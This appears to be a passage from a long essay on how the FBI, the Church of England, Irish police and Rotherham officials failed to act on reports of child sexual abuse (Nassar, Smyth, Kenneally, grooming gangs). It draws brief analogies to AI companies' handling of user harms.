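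The Indianapolis Star finally brought the complaints together. On August 4, 2016, it described how USA Gymnastics had failed to report abusive coaches. The article prompted a former gymnast to write to the paper about Nassar that morning, and two more contacted it within the month. Their accounts were especially good evidence because the paper had not yet named him. The first woman also went to the campus police, and the university suspended Nassar the next day. By September 25, at least 16 women had filed criminal complaints. When the police searched Nassar's home, they found hard drives containing child sexual abuse images in the trash he had put out, which was still there because the garbage truck was late. The FBI's Lansing office learned of the allegations from the police and the news, and opened its own investigation on October 5. Nassar later pleaded guilty in three courts, which sentenced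 him to at least 140 years in total.

About 70 or more athletes say that Nassar abused them between July 2015 and September 2016, a figure Horowitz took from civil court documents. For many of them, the abuse began before the FBI knew anything, and for others afterward. A call to the local police might not have stopped it, because Michigan officials had believed Nassar before. But those officials had looked at one complaint at a time, and the FBI could have given them three more complaints.

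### Why nobody noticed that the case was missing

By the fall of 2015, several organizations knew about the allegations, and most had some reason to think that another was handling them. Scott Blackmun, the Olympic Committee's chief executive, knew that USA Gymnastics planned to go to the FBI but never checked whether it had. He said he understood that Nassar would no longer treat gymnasts, but Penny said the two men never discussed it. USA Gymnastics thought the FBI's Detroit office had the case. The FBI's Lansing office, which should have received the case, did not know about it.

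The FBI's silence was consistent with all of these beliefs. Investigators often keep quiet about an open case, so USA Gymnastics could not tell from the silence whether an office was working hard on the case or had never received the file. In September Penny asked Larry Buendorf, the Olympic Committee's head of security and a former Secret Service agent, to use his contacts to find out more. FBI agents in Colorado advised that Penny stay in touch with Indianapolis, the office that had lost the case. When Buendorf mentioned the matter to Blackmun, Blackmun said he already knew, and the conversation ended.

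No FBI rule required the receiving office to confirm that a case had arrived. If the Indianapolis agents had needed confirmation from Lansing, they would have had a reason to notice within days that it was missing. This gap is an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, and it can also occur when an AI company refers a user to the police.

### Did people protect themselves?

Another explanation is that officials kept quiet to protect themselves or their employers. There is plenty of evidence for this at the two sports bodies. USA Gymnastics and Nassar agreed on false excuses for his absence from events, and the organization then let him retire as though nothing had happened. It told him not to contact gymnasts but did not tell its employees about the ban, so they could not enforce it. Nassar texted a gymnast almost immediately. In November 2016, after Texas police said they would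 return to the training center with a search warrant, Penny had an employee remove records about Nassar. Penny declined to answer questions about this, citing legal privilege.

At the Olympic Committee, an email from Penny naming Nassar was deleted from the accounts of Blackmun and another executive, Alan Ashley. Blackmun said he believed he had deleted his copy, and at first suggested he had done so because he was worried about Russian hackers. Ashley said he did not remember the email. Blackmun also described a meeting he had called in 2015 to check the committee's response, but withdrew the story after McPhee and Dowden found no record of the meeting and nobody who remembered it. McPhee and Dowden concluded that the committee and USA Gymnastics had both tried to protect their own interests.

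Michigan's attorney general came to a similar view of the university. The State of Michigan's *MSU Investigation Update* (2018) refers to the "indifference and institutional protection that existed at MSU".

FBI officials also had things to hide. In the fall of 2015 Jay Abbott, who ran the Indianapolis office, met Penny at a bar to discuss a possible job at the Olympic Committee. Abbott later applied for the job, did not get it, and twice told the inspector general's investigators that he had not applied. The inspector general found that Abbott had violated the FBI's conflict-of-interest policy.

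In February 2017, after reporters began asking about the delay, the Indianapolis supervisor wrote up the telephone interview from 17 months earlier. He used his memory and a page of notes, and ignored his colleague's notes. The summary contained statements that the gymnast said she had never made, and some of them could have helped Nassar's defense.

But most of this deception came after the original mistakes. By the time Abbott discussed the job, the agents had let five weeks pass without an interview and had told USA Gymnastics about a transfer that never arrived. The false summary came much later. A wish to avoid blame is a very good explanation for why the Indianapolis office misrepresented what it had done, but a weaker one for why it did so little in the first place.

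By contrast, Horowitz describes no conflict of interest in the Los Angeles office and no earlier mistake that its agents needed to hide. They worked hard on the case but still failed to tell Lansing or the local police. This suggests the FBI could lose track of such a case without anyone wanting to conceal it.

USA Gymnastics is harder to classify. Penny went to the FBI, pressed it to interview the gymnasts and offered to fly one of them to Indianapolis. USA Gymnastics went back to the FBI when nothing happened. But it also kept the allegations from Michigan State, and from the gymnastics club and the high school where Nassar treated girls, so some of the failures to share information were deliberate. A rule about confirming transfers might have fixed the failure between the FBI's Indianapolis and Lansing offices, but it would not have made USA Gymnastics warn Nassar's other employers.

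### Settlements and new rules

Michigan State agreed in 2018 to pay $500 million, with $425 million for 332 people and the rest for future claims. The Justice Department settled with victims for $138.7 million over the FBI's failures, according to Fox News' *FBI must do more to fight sex crimes against children*. The Olympic Committee fired Ashley the day McPhee and Dowden's report appeared (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The Justice Department declined to prosecute either Abbott or the supervisor.

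The FBI accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations. Its director, Christopher Wray, told senators in 2021 that the bureau was doing everything in its power to make sure this never happened again, a promise that the Office of Senator Durbin (2024) later quoted back to him. When one office transfers a child abuse case to another, the two must now speak to each other, confirm receipt and record both steps. The FBI also clarified when agents must report suspected abuse to local police and social services, and trained its staff on these requirements.

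### What agents did under the new rules

The inspector general's office then checked whether agents were following the rules. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Tips* (2024) examined 327 case files, tips and requests between FBI offices from October 2021 to February 2023, all involving alleged physical sexual abuse of a child. The auditors picked 293 at random and 34 because they looked risky. They warn against generalizing the results to all FBI cases.

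| What the rules required | Number tested | Files showing compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Interview a child in person | 149 | 98% |
| Use a trained interviewer for a child | 149 | 95% |
| Act on or refer ongoing abuse within 24 hours | 122 | 60% |
| Report suspected abuse to local police | 125 | 53% |
| Report suspected abuse to social services | 116 | 50% |
| Make those reports within 24 hours | 100 | 43% |
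| Confirm and fully document a transfer between offices | 26 | 4% |

Compliance was worst for the rule on transfers between offices, which most directly addressed the Nassar case. Only one of 26 transfers complied fully, and 19 had no record of any contact between the offices. The new office still assigned 21 of the 26 cases within 24 hours. The other five waited between 2 and 15 days, and four of those had no record of any of the required notices. These delays were few, but they were the kind the rule was supposed to prevent.

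Poor paperwork also accounts for some of the missing reports to local police. In 45 of the 59 cases without a documented report, the auditors found signs that the police knew about the allegation or were already involved. They found no such signs in the other 14. In 35 cases, social services apparently did not know about the allegation.

The reforms had some effect. Agents recorded 565 reports of suspected abuse in the FBI's central file in 2022, compared with 108 in 2020. The true number for 2022 was probably higher, because agents had entered only 17% of the reports in the audit's sample. The auditors could not measure improvement on most of the other rules because they had no comparable figures from before 2021. The high scores for interviews, for example, may partly reflect good practice that predated the reforms.

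Software may have helped more than written instructions did. Agents acted on ongoing abuse within 24 hours in 68% of cases recorded in the FBI's newer tip system, compared with 44% of those recorded only in the older case system. The newer system lets agents mark a tip as time-sensitive, which highlights it in red and requires extra review by managers. Agents acted in time on 16 of the 21 tips they marked. But they often chose which system to use, so they may have put cases they already considered urgent into the newer one.

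The wording of the new rules was part of the problem. The FBI told the inspector general that its revised policy required agents to report suspected abuse. But the policy still allowed them not to tell local police if they knew the FBI was already investigating. An agent in Los Angeles in 2016 could have relied on that exception. The FBI has since drafted a narrower exception.

The auditors thought 42 of the 327 files might need immediate attention. One was about a registered sex offender whom a victim had reported in December 2021. The FBI opened an investigation within about two weeks but took no appropriate action for more than a year, and did not tell the local police. Meanwhile, the man allegedly abused at least one more child over 15 months. Federal prosecutors indicted him after the auditors raised the case.

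The FBI replied that most of the 42 files had needed only better documentation or no action, and that a "handful" had needed further work. The auditors counted 18 files in which the FBI had promised further action and 17 in which it had promised new documentation. They checked those 35 files more than three months later and, for 14 of them, could not confirm that the FBI had done everything it promised. The FBI finished the work after the auditors asked again.

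Agents also had too many cases. Thirty of them had more than 40 open cases each, and one with about 60 told the auditors that heavy workloads were the main reason abuse cases fell "through the cracks". Fifteen field offices had asked to move a total of 19 agents into this work for 2023, and headquarters approved one. The FBI accepted all 11 of the audit's recommendations. Whenever supervisors review a file, they must now check whether the agent was required to notify the police or social services and, if so, whether the agent did.

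## John Smyth and Bill Kenneally: warnings handled in private

A newspaper was the first to bring together the complaints about Larry Nassar. In John Smyth's case, a clergyman did this within a month of the first disclosure and wrote that the acts were crimes. The people who read his report settled the matter privately with Smyth, who went on to abuse boys in Africa.

Smyth was a prominent English barrister and a lay reader in the Church of England, someone who helps lead services without being ordained. He also chaired the Iwerne Trust, which supported evangelical holiday camps for boys from elite private schools. Between 1977 and 1982 he caned boys and young men, mostly in a shed in his garden in Winchester, telling them this would atone for their sins. The beatings drew blood, and one victim received about 800 strokes in a day.

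The fullest account is *Independent Learning Lessons Review John Smyth QC* (Makin, 2024). Keith Makin, a former director of social services, wrote it for the Archbishops' Council, one of the Church's governing bodies, which paid for the review and set its terms. Witnesses could decline to take part, and one man who had received the 1982 report did so because of poor health. But Makin had unusually good documents, including letters and notes from the time that David Fletcher, the clergyman who led the camps, had kept and handed over.

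### The report of March 1982

Some people were uneasy about Smyth years earlier. In 1979 a housemaster at Winchester College, a boarding school where Smyth found many of his victims, wrote to some parents about Smyth's "irresponsible behaviour". In January 1982 a student facing an especially severe beating for his 21st birthday wrote to Fletcher under a false name, threatening to tell the police and the press if the beatings did not stop. When nothing seemed to happen, the student tried to kill himself.

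About a week later another victim went to Mark Ruston, a vicar in Cambridge with ties to the camps. Ruston interviewed 13 victims and learned of 22 in all. His report of March 6 described the beatings and called them "technically all criminal offences" under an 1861 law on assault, although it left out some of the injuries he had recorded in his notes. He sent it to seven men connected with the camps, five of whom were, like him, Church of England clergy.

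Several replied that the report was horrific. Ruston and five of the others met at a London club ten days later. Their agenda did not mention the victims' welfare and was based on the assumption that Smyth still had a future with the group. They asked Smyth to stay away from his victims, stop working with young men and see a psychiatrist, and nobody told the police. John Eddison, one of the clergymen, called Smyth's acceptance of these conditions the "price of our silence".

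Smyth preached in church the morning after Fletcher delivered the terms. In July he took two victims to a Christian house party, where they helped with activities for young people. If Smyth refused the conditions, the group would go to the council of Scripture Union, a Christian charity, but Fletcher admitted to Ruston that he had not told Smyth this. The plan did not involve the police, and it was difficult to carry out because disclosure would have exposed the men who had kept quiet. Eddison recognized in March that they were risking their own reputations, and they had more to lose with each further month of silence.

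Makin argues that it was for the police to decide whether to prosecute. They might not have done so. Some people told Makin that officers in 1982 would have seen the beatings as punishment between consenting adults, but several victims were under 18 when the beatings began.

### How a crime became a pastoral matter

Ruston's readers called Smyth's conduct "grossly abnormal" in their notes, but they normalized the reports by filing them under categories that did not require a call to the police. NASA's engineers normalized damaged seals differently, by coming to see them as ordinary through long exposure.

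One category was medical. Ian Lodge Patch, a psychiatrist whom Fletcher consulted, described "passive homosexual activity" but also warned that Smyth was dangerous and should not work with young men again. Roger Combes, one of the seven recipients, remembered Ruston passing on a consultant psychiatrist's opinion that the abuse was "sexual but it's not criminal". Another was theological. Smyth's letters attributed his conduct to a misreading of the Bible. People can treat an illness or correct a theological error discreetly. When an institution puts a harm in a new category, as OpenAI did when it treated misbehavior by its models as a research matter, it also decides who will deal with it.

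The descriptions became milder as they spread. John Thorn, the headmaster of Winchester College, told a chaplain that Smyth had inappropriately used "corporal punishment", which was still legal in schools. In 1987 Ruston preached a sermon that described the abuse as an "experiment" by some Cambridge students and did not mention Smyth. At least once, someone deliberately considered giving a milder description. Notes from a meeting Ruston attended in May 1982 include the line "better that John Thorn should think it was 'ordinary'".

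Clergy also offered victims pastoral care. Hugh Palmer twice visited the student who had tried to kill himself, and Andrew Cornes wrote to offer support to another victim, who remembered feeling "a weight lifted off my shoulders". Some victims later suspected that such contact was a way to keep watch on them. Palmer and Cornes firmly deny this, and Makin does not establish that anyone organized such monitoring. The care may well have been sincere, but it did nothing to stop Smyth. Cornes said he thought the matter was being dealt with.

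### What later recipients believed

Siloing explains much of the Nassar case but less of this one, because so many people knew about Smyth's abuse. By September 1982 they included at least one bishop, several other clergy and some of their wives. People who asked Fletcher about it over the following decades said he told them it had been dealt with as the parents and victims wished. But the group had consulted only three or four sets of parents, one of which wanted to involve the authorities, and Makin found no evidence that anyone had asked the victims.

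Word of the abuse spread less within Scripture Union. Christian Today's *Scripture Union strongly criticised over John Smyth abuse failures* reports that an independent review for the charity found that three employees knew of the abuse but did not tell the wider organization. Smyth's own trust funded their jobs. They had not kept it entirely to themselves, however, since letters in the Makin review show that the charity's general director knew by 1982 and wanted the headmaster told.

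What people did depended partly on how much they heard:

| When | Who | What he heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Justin Welby, then an oil company employee in Paris | His chaplain said Smyth was "not a nice man" | He put it down to a clash of personalities |
| 1982 | Andrew Cornes, clergyman | A victim told him about the abuse | He thought others were dealing with it |
| 1983 | David Jackman, minister in Southampton | He received an outline of Ruston's report | His church turned Smyth away |
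| 1984 | Michael Cassidy, head of a mission in Africa | A clergyman raised concerns and he asked for details | Smyth's appointment went ahead |
| 2013 | Justin Welby, Archbishop of Canterbury | The Bishop of Ely alerted his office | He believed the police had the case |

Jackman received one of the most detailed warnings and acted on it. A member of the committee for a preaching tour by the evangelist Billy Graham also confronted Smyth after hearing from Fletcher, and Smyth left the committee. These warnings kept him out of particular posts in England, but he could still look for one where people knew less. Makin found a letter in which Eddison suggested that Smyth might consider moving abroad, but found no firm evidence of an organized plan to send him.

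In May 1984 the clergyman David MacInnes learned that Cassidy's organization, African Enterprise, had appointed Smyth. After a long conversation with Cassidy, MacInnes reported that the arrangements were "far too advanced to be reversed". Smyth moved to Zimbabwe that summer and set up camps for boys. In 1989 the entire board of the British trust that supported him resigned over his use of physical punishment and nudity, but other supporters kept sending money. A 16-year-old boy, Guide Nyachuru, later died at one of the camps in suspicious circumstances. The lawyer David Coltart collected 14 sworn statements from people Smyth had abused. Despite attempts to prosecute him, Smyth was still free when he moved to South Africa in 2001. The BBC's *Why the CofE and other big institutions still fail to protect children* reports that scores of boys were affected in Britain and Africa, far more than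 the 22 Ruston knew of.

The Church had another chance to act after a victim sought help in 2012. In 2013, a safeguarding adviser in the diocese of Ely phoned a police contact and later met two more senior officers. The police did not record a crime. The Bishop of Ely, Stephen Conway, wrote to a church leader in South Africa but did not follow up when he got no reply. Church leaders believed that the adviser had reported a crime, and nobody asked for a reference number. The police in Hampshire opened a full investigation only in 2017, after Channel 4 broadcast the story. Smyth died the next year without facing trial.

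### Replies to Makin

Combes told Makin that he had handed Ruston's report back unread and did not learn how serious the abuse was until 2017. Makin thought this very unlikely, since a glance at the first page would have shown him this. George Carey, who later became Archbishop of Canterbury, ran a theological college where Smyth studied in 1983. MacInnes said he had sent Carey an outline of the report, but Carey denies seeing it. John Woolmer, a teacher at Winchester College, said a student had told him about the abuse in confidence and that he had taken it for ordinary corporal punishment. He has said he regrets not doing more.

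Some of these replies are more believable if the person had heard only a milder description of the abuse. The clergyman Vaughan Roberts, for example, told Makin that he had known "something" had happened but that nobody had told him how severe it was, according to a passage quoted by The Other Cheek, a religious news site. Someone who heard only about "corporal punishment" can honestly say years later that he did not know about the abuse, but that defense is much weaker for those who received Ruston's report.

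Makin held Fletcher, who died before the review appeared, most responsible for the failure to stop Smyth. He also found that Welby could and should have ensured in 2013 that someone formally reported Smyth. Welby stood down as archbishop and admitted that he had personally failed to ensure an energetic investigation. He has since disputed some of the findings. Christian Today's *Church of England releases final report on Makin Review* reports his argument that later evidence confirmed that the police had been told and had asked the Church not to investigate, in case it harmed their own inquiries. Such a request would be a good reason for the Church not to question witnesses itself, but it would not explain why nobody pursued the unanswered letter to South Africa or checked over the next three years whether the police were doing anything.

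The Church withdrew some clergy's permission to lead services while it considered their actions. In its November 2024 statement, which appears in Thinking Anglicans' *Review by Keith Makin into Church's handling of Smyth case*, it also promised to look for evidence that would support disciplinary proceedings. By June 2026 it had accepted 24 of Makin's 27 recommendations in full and three in part, according to Law & Religion UK's *Recommendations on Makin Review* (2026).

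### Bill Kenneally and the police in Waterford

Bill Kenneally was an accountant and basketball coach in Waterford, in southeastern Ireland. He came from a powerful political family, and his uncle John Shine was a senior Catholic priest. Kenneally eventually pleaded guilty to sexually assaulting 15 boys. In June 2026 a statutory Commission of Investigation published its report on how the authorities had dealt with him. Its chairman, the retired judge Michael White, had to assess the police by the standards of the time.

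The Journal's *Bill Kenneally report finds 'clear and serious dereliction of duty' by gardaí* states that Kenneally was abusing 11 boys in 1985. That year, a 14-year-old boy walked into a police station and said that Kenneally had assaulted him. The gardaí (Irish police) told him he was too young to make a statement and did not contact his parents.

In November 1987 a father reported that Kenneally had abused his son, but insisted the boy would not make a formal statement. Sean Cashman, the acting chief superintendent, got the impression there might be ten or twelve victims, and the father gave him three names. Cashman telephoned Kenneally's uncle Billy, a former member of parliament, and told him about the complaint. On December 30 Kenneally came to the station with Billy Kenneally and Shine, and met Cashman and another senior officer, P.J. Hayes, who was a close friend of Shine's.

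Kenneally admitted abusing boys and mentioned handcuffs. The officers let him leave without arresting him, and they did not search his house, where White is certain they would have found Polaroid photographs. White found that they had enough grounds for an arrest and a search even without a statement.

At Cashman's suggestion, the uncles had already begun arranging for Kenneally to see a psychiatrist. White concluded that the referral did nothing for the victims and "acted as a smokescreen". Four other people alleged that Kenneally abused them after the meeting at the station.

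Other people who learned of the abuse also left Kenneally free to continue. A boy showed a photograph of a naked boy tied up to the principal of the school where Kenneally coached. When the boy said in early 1988 that the abuse was continuing, the principal promised to remove Kenneally at the end of the season, in May or June. In 1989 a pediatrician recorded that two patients had described Kenneally's abuse of boys, but the regional health board took no action to protect children. In 2001 a victim's partner asked Kenneally's cousin Brendan, then a member of parliament, to stop him. Brendan sent Kenneally to a psychiatrist again, which White called "nonsense". The police did not investigate properly until another victim came forward in 2012.

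White found Cashman, and to a lesser extent Hayes, guilty of "a clear and serious dereliction of duty, even by 1987 standards". The finding allowed for the local force's lack of preparation. Ní Aodha of the Press Association reports that the commission wrote that Waterford's police then had "no experience and no idea" how to prevent or prosecute such crimes. But an officer would have known how to search a house even without experience of child abuse cases.

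Lawyers for several survivors had accused Cashman of colluding to protect Kenneally and perverting the course of justice. White had "no doubt" that Kenneally received "objectively favourable treatment", but he found no evidence of widespread collusion. WLR FM, a local radio station, reported that White also found no evidence that either uncle had interfered in the police investigation. Cashman denied any cover-up and told the commission that Kenneally had assured him he would seek psychiatric help, according to The Journal's *Taoiseach backs Kenneally report recommendation for new offence of 'dereliction of duty'*.

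O'Connell (2026) argues in *There was no collusion in the failure to stop Bill Kenneally* that shame and social status protected Kenneally without his uncles having to ask for anything. The telephone call to his uncle fits that explanation well, because the police would probably not have given such a warning to a coach from an ordinary family.

White also found that Irish law had no clear offence covering a public official who seriously neglects a duty without otherwise breaking the law. He asked the country's Law Reform Commission to consider one, but warned that it would be hard to separate a crime from incompetence. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, supported the idea and apologized to the victims on behalf of the state. They are to receive compensation (Sherlock, 2026, *Bill Kenneally victims to receive compensation after State apology*). In the *Statement by Garda Commissioner Justin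 Kelly* (2026), the police commissioner accepted the findings in full. Kenneally had died in custody the month before.

### Whom privacy protected

The men who dealt with Smyth said they were protecting his victims. Some victims told Makin that they would have opposed a police report in 1982 because they feared for their careers. But they were adults by then, and the group could have asked them. The group's letters show at least as much concern for other things. Eddison wanted the matter "sealed off" with "no more leaks", and Fletcher told Makin he had feared that publicity would do "the work of God immense damage". One member, Dick Knight, wrote to Smyth that the priorities were the young men's long-term welfare, the reputation of the camps, and Smyth's own "Christian usefulness and fulfilment". Knight seems to have seen no conflict between protecting the victims, the institution and the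 offender.

The motives in Waterford are harder to establish, partly because no comparable collection of letters has been found. Cashman's actions mainly benefited Kenneally and his family. But some victims' families also wanted privacy, including the father who refused a formal statement and the family in 2001 that wanted Kenneally stopped without going to the police. The people who received the complaints should have taken these reasonable wishes seriously, but the wishes did not justify leaving other boys in danger.

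Makin called the Smyth case a cover-up, and White declined to find widespread collusion in the Kenneally case, but the two verdicts concern different conduct. Ruston's group knew it was dealing with crimes and hid them from the police. Cashman was a police officer who failed to use powers he already had. White's finding is therefore compatible with a good deal of favoritism.

Further complaints would probably not have changed either outcome. Ruston had 13 consistent accounts, and Cashman had an admission from the abuser, so neither was waiting for stronger evidence. Both relied on the offender's promise to get help and had no good way to find out whether he was still abusing boys. A search in Waterford would probably have identified more victims, and a police inquiry in England could have created a record for African Enterprise to find.

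Private arrangements of this kind still exist outside churches and police stations. Joanna Nicolas, a social worker who advises institutions on abuse, told the BBC about a financial company where managers used to warn young women to keep away from a senior colleague who made the company money. The practice ended after one of the company's leaders noticed he was giving the warning again and asked himself what he was doing. The senior colleague then left the company.

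## Rotherham and the national inquiries: complainants who were not believed

In Rotherham, a former coal and steel town in northern England, officials often disbelieved people who reported abuse, or thought the victims had chosen it. By contrast, the people who read Mark Ruston's report on John Smyth believed it, and the police in Waterford heard Bill Kenneally admit what he had done.

Louise Casey's *National Audit on Group-Based Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2025), a review for the British government, describes how the abuse in Rotherham usually worked. A young man posed as a girl's boyfriend and gave her presents, alcohol and drugs. He then introduced her to older men who expected sex and used violence to control her. Many of the men were brothers or cousins, and around 70% of those who offended in groups worked in the nighttime economy. The girls often went missing for days.

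In October 2013 Rotherham's council commissioned an inquiry from Alexis Jay, a former chief social work adviser to the Scottish government. She could not compel anyone to testify, but she read confidential files. Her *Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Exploitation in Rotherham* (2014) covers 1997 to 2013 and estimates that men exploited at least 1,400 children.

### Where the figure of 1,400 came from

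Jay began with a list of 988 children whom social workers or the police already knew about. Her team read a random sample of the files and found clear evidence of sexual exploitation in 95% of them. If that rate held for the whole list, about 940 of the children were victims. She then added children from other records, including those of a council youth project and minutes of meetings about children at risk.

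The estimate is a judgment based on files, and no court has tested most of it. Jay called it conservative because she could not count children who had never come to any agency's attention. The names behind it came largely from records that the authorities and the youth project already held, so someone had noticed most of these children and written something down.

### What officials said about the girls

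By the age of 12, one girl in Jay's report had told the authorities that she had had sex with five men. Two of the men admitted it to the police, who only cautioned them. At a meeting about her safety, a detective argued against classifying her as sexually abused because he thought she had consented every time. Everyone else at the meeting overruled him.

Another girl was 11 when she said that men had sexually assaulted her and another child. At 12 she was found drunk in a car with a suspected abuser who had indecent photographs of her on his phone. Her father gathered details of where the abuse had happened and who was responsible, and the youth project passed them to the authorities. A social care manager still recorded that she was not at risk of exploitation and closed the case. Less than a month later, police found her in a derelict house with another child and several men. They arrested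 her for being drunk and disorderly but did not arrest any of the men.

Jay concluded that the police had regarded many of the victims with contempt. In two cases, fathers tracked down their daughters and tried to remove them from houses where men were abusing them, and the police arrested the fathers. A later review for the South Yorkshire Police and Crime Commissioner (2018) could examine Rotherham only briefly, but the people who spoke to the reviewer supported Jay's account of serious police failings in the early 2000s.

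Such contempt makes repeated reports count for much less. Three independent complaints made it 91% likely that the rowing coach was harmful. That assumed each complaint was ten times as likely to be made if it was true as if it was false. An officer who thinks that "girls like that" will say anything might put the ratio at only one and a half. Three complaints would then raise the probability from 1% to about 3%, and it would take twelve to pass 50%.

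The officers also saw girls who drank, ran away and went around with older men as unreliable witnesses, when these were common signs of exploitation. Abusers chose girls who already had little credibility, then gave them drugs and alcohol that damaged it further. Several of these signs in a girl's file should have made her complaint more believable. AI companies could make a similar mistake by discounting complaints from distressed chatbot users whose distress is part of the harm.

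Prosecutors' guidelines contained a version of this mistake until 2013. They stressed whether a witness was reliable and her story consistent, and Casey found that prosecutors had dropped cases as a result. Some of the girls had gaps in their accounts because their abusers had drugged them. The guidelines have changed, but Casey heard about a judge in 2024 who remarked on the "promiscuous" behavior of a 13-year-old victim.

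### The reports of 2002, 2003 and 2006

The council's youth project, Risky Business, began working with exploited girls in 1997. Its staff knew many of the victims well and regularly told the police and social services about them. Senior people in both organizations thought the youth workers were exaggerating.

In 2002 a researcher working with the project drafted a report for a study funded by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. She described many girls whom men had coerced into sex and accused senior managers of ignorance and indifference. Police and council officials disputed her data, and some suggested she had made things up. Several people told Jay that officials had been personally hostile to the researcher, who never finished the last part of her work. Jay found that the disputed material was largely accurate and that officials had effectively suppressed the report.

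Angie Heal, an analyst at South Yorkshire Police, wrote the next two reports. Her 2003 report linked sexual exploitation to the local drug trade, and her 2006 report to guns and violence. Officials did not suppress Heal's reports, but Jay found that they took no action on them.

Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice explains the treatment of the girls well and that of the youth workers fairly well, since the youth workers had less professional standing than the social workers and detectives they were trying to persuade. It explains the response to Heal less convincingly, because she worked for the police and was writing about drugs and guns, which her employer took seriously. Competing priorities probably mattered in her case. National targets in those years pushed police forces toward burglary and car crime, and a large investigation with frightened witnesses would have taken officers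 away from both.

The same information had much more effect once a newspaper had it. In 2012 Andrew Norfolk of The Times used confidential documents to show how much the authorities in Rotherham had known, and the council commissioned Jay's inquiry the following year. Casey inspected the council soon after Jay reported, by which time it had closed Risky Business as a separate service. In the *Casey Report* (2015), she wrote that the council had been "repeatedly told by its own youth service what was happening". Many of the councillors and staff she met still denied that the problem was as serious as Jay had found.

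Outside inspectors had not forced the council to act. In UK Parliament's *Jay Report exposes local government and Ofted failures in Rotherham* (2014), a committee of MPs criticized serious flaws in inspections by Ofsted, the national inspectorate for schools and children's services. The MPs also asked for an investigation into missing council papers.

Some prosecutions eventually followed. By the time of Casey's audit, prosecutors had charged 83 people under Operation Stovewood, the National Crime Agency's investigation into Rotherham. Of those, 42 had been convicted and 12 acquitted.

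### Ethnicity and the fear of seeming racist

Most of the victims in Jay's files described their abusers as "Asian", which in Britain usually means South Asian and in Rotherham mostly meant men of Pakistani heritage. Several council staff told Jay they had been nervous about mentioning this because people might think them racist. Others remembered managers telling them not to mention it. But Jay found no evidence that these worries had influenced social workers' decisions about individual children.

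People often miss that distinction in public debate. Fear of seeming racist could explain why councillors avoided discussing the abuse with the town's Pakistani community, and why official papers were vague about the perpetrators. It doesn't explain why police arrested a drunk 12-year-old and left the men alone, or why a detective thought a child had consented. Contempt for the girls better explains those decisions. Officials could have felt both, and each would have made it easier to do nothing.

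Casey found that police had not recorded ethnicity for two-thirds of perpetrators nationally, so the data could not support any national conclusion. In Greater Manchester, South Yorkshire and West Yorkshire, where police had better records, men of Asian ethnicity made up a disproportionate share of suspects for group-based exploitation. Casey thought this, together with local reviews and prominent prosecutions, was enough to "warrant further examination".

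Her finding is narrower than many people on either side have claimed. The three forces cover places with well-known cases, where police may have looked harder for this kind of offender than elsewhere. Their figures are for suspects rather than proven offenders. A group can be overrepresented among suspects without making up most of them or committing most child abuse.

Casey objects to the opposite claim, that most such offenders are white, because it rests on data that mix very different crimes. A 2020 Home Office research paper had concluded from earlier studies that group offenders were most commonly white. The newest police dataset counts any sexual offense with physical contact by two or more people against a child. Of the 4,228 it recorded in 2023, only 719, or 17%, were exploitation of the Rotherham kind. Another 26% happened within families, and many of the rest involved children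 abusing other children. Analysts also classify each case within about three months and don't update it, although the other men involved often come to light later. The ethnic mix of all 4,228 cases would therefore be a poor guide to the 719, even if the police had recorded ethnicity properly.

Some researchers distrust any focus on ethnicity. Ella Cockbain, a crime scientist, and Waqas Tufail, a sociologist, argued in *Failing Victims, Fuelling Hate* (2020) that the popular image of "Muslim grooming gangs" rested on poor studies, encouraged racism and drew attention away from other victims. Their paper came out five years before the audit, so it does not address the audit's police data. Casey shares their concern about racism but thinks officials who avoided the question of ethnicity for years left a gap that people with malicious motives could fill.

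### The grooming gangs inquiry

Casey made twelve recommendations, including a national inquiry, and the government accepted all of them, according to ESCB's *National audit on group-based child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025). She wanted the inquiry partly because institutions had resisted examining themselves. One local inquiry had taken almost five years and cost £5 million.

The Independent Inquiry into Grooming Gangs (2026) published its terms of reference on March 31. Anne Longfield, a former children's commissioner for England, chairs the inquiry, which has three years and £65 million to complete its work. Unlike Jay in Rotherham, Longfield can compel witnesses and demand documents, and no area can refuse a local investigation. But the inquiry cannot decide whether anyone is legally liable (law firm Bevan Brittan, *National inquiry into grooming gangs is launched*). Under the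 government's statement of April 13 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the inquiry must examine the role of ethnicity, religion and culture in the crimes. It must also consider whether worries about community relations affected how officials responded.

The inquiry named its first investigation areas in June, and national hearings on accountability were due to begin by the end of 2026 (Lepone, 2026, *First investigation areas announced for grooming gang inquiry*). In September it added Birmingham and Wales (Thompson, 2026, *Grooming gangs inquiry expanded to Wales*). It has also promised to make early recommendations and check later whether anyone has carried them out (quoted in Social Work Today). This is a sensible response to what Casey describes as a cycle of scandal, brief government activity and no lasting improvement.

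*Policing Marks One Year Since Casey Audit on Group-Based CSE* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that the National Crime Agency is leading Operation Beaconport, a review of cases that police had closed without charges. Casey describes how Paul Smith, an analyst at West Yorkshire Police, searched old records in 2016 for likely victims from 2007 to 2014, using signs such as repeatedly going missing. A search like that doesn't depend on any one officer having believed the child.

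### Three national inquiries

Rotherham might have been an unusually bad council with an unusually bad police force. Three national inquiries looked at a much wider range of institutions:

| Inquiry | Final report | Survivors who gave accounts | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse | 2017 | About 8,000 in private sessions | 57 public case studies, and allegations about more than 4,000 institutions |
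| England and Wales's Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) | 2022 | More than 6,000 through its Truth Project | 15 investigations, with 725 witnesses at public hearings |
| New Zealand's Abuse in Care inquiry | 2024 | More than 2,300 | State and religious care, mainly from 1950 to 1999 |

All three found institutions that had disbelieved children, protected their own reputations and let accused adults move to other posts. IICSA, which Jay chaired from 2016, found an extreme example in Lambeth, south London. By 2020 the council knew of 705 former residents of three children's homes who had complained of sexual abuse. Over several decades, it had disciplined only one senior employee for their part in what happened.

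In New Zealand, a psychiatric label could leave a child with almost no chance of being believed. In the 1970s, staff at Lake Alice psychiatric hospital punished children with electric shocks. Staff also read the children's letters, so Hake Halo, a boy from the Pacific island of Niue, drew faces in his letters to his grandmother and wrote about the shocks in Niuean in speech bubbles. His report got out, but an official inquiry in 1977 largely accepted the hospital's explanation. In 2021, the police admitted that they had failed to investigate the complaints properly.

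Many children never reported anything. People who spoke to the Australian commission about being abused as children had taken almost 24 years on average to tell anyone. Those who did speak up as children often said that adults had called them liars or punished them.

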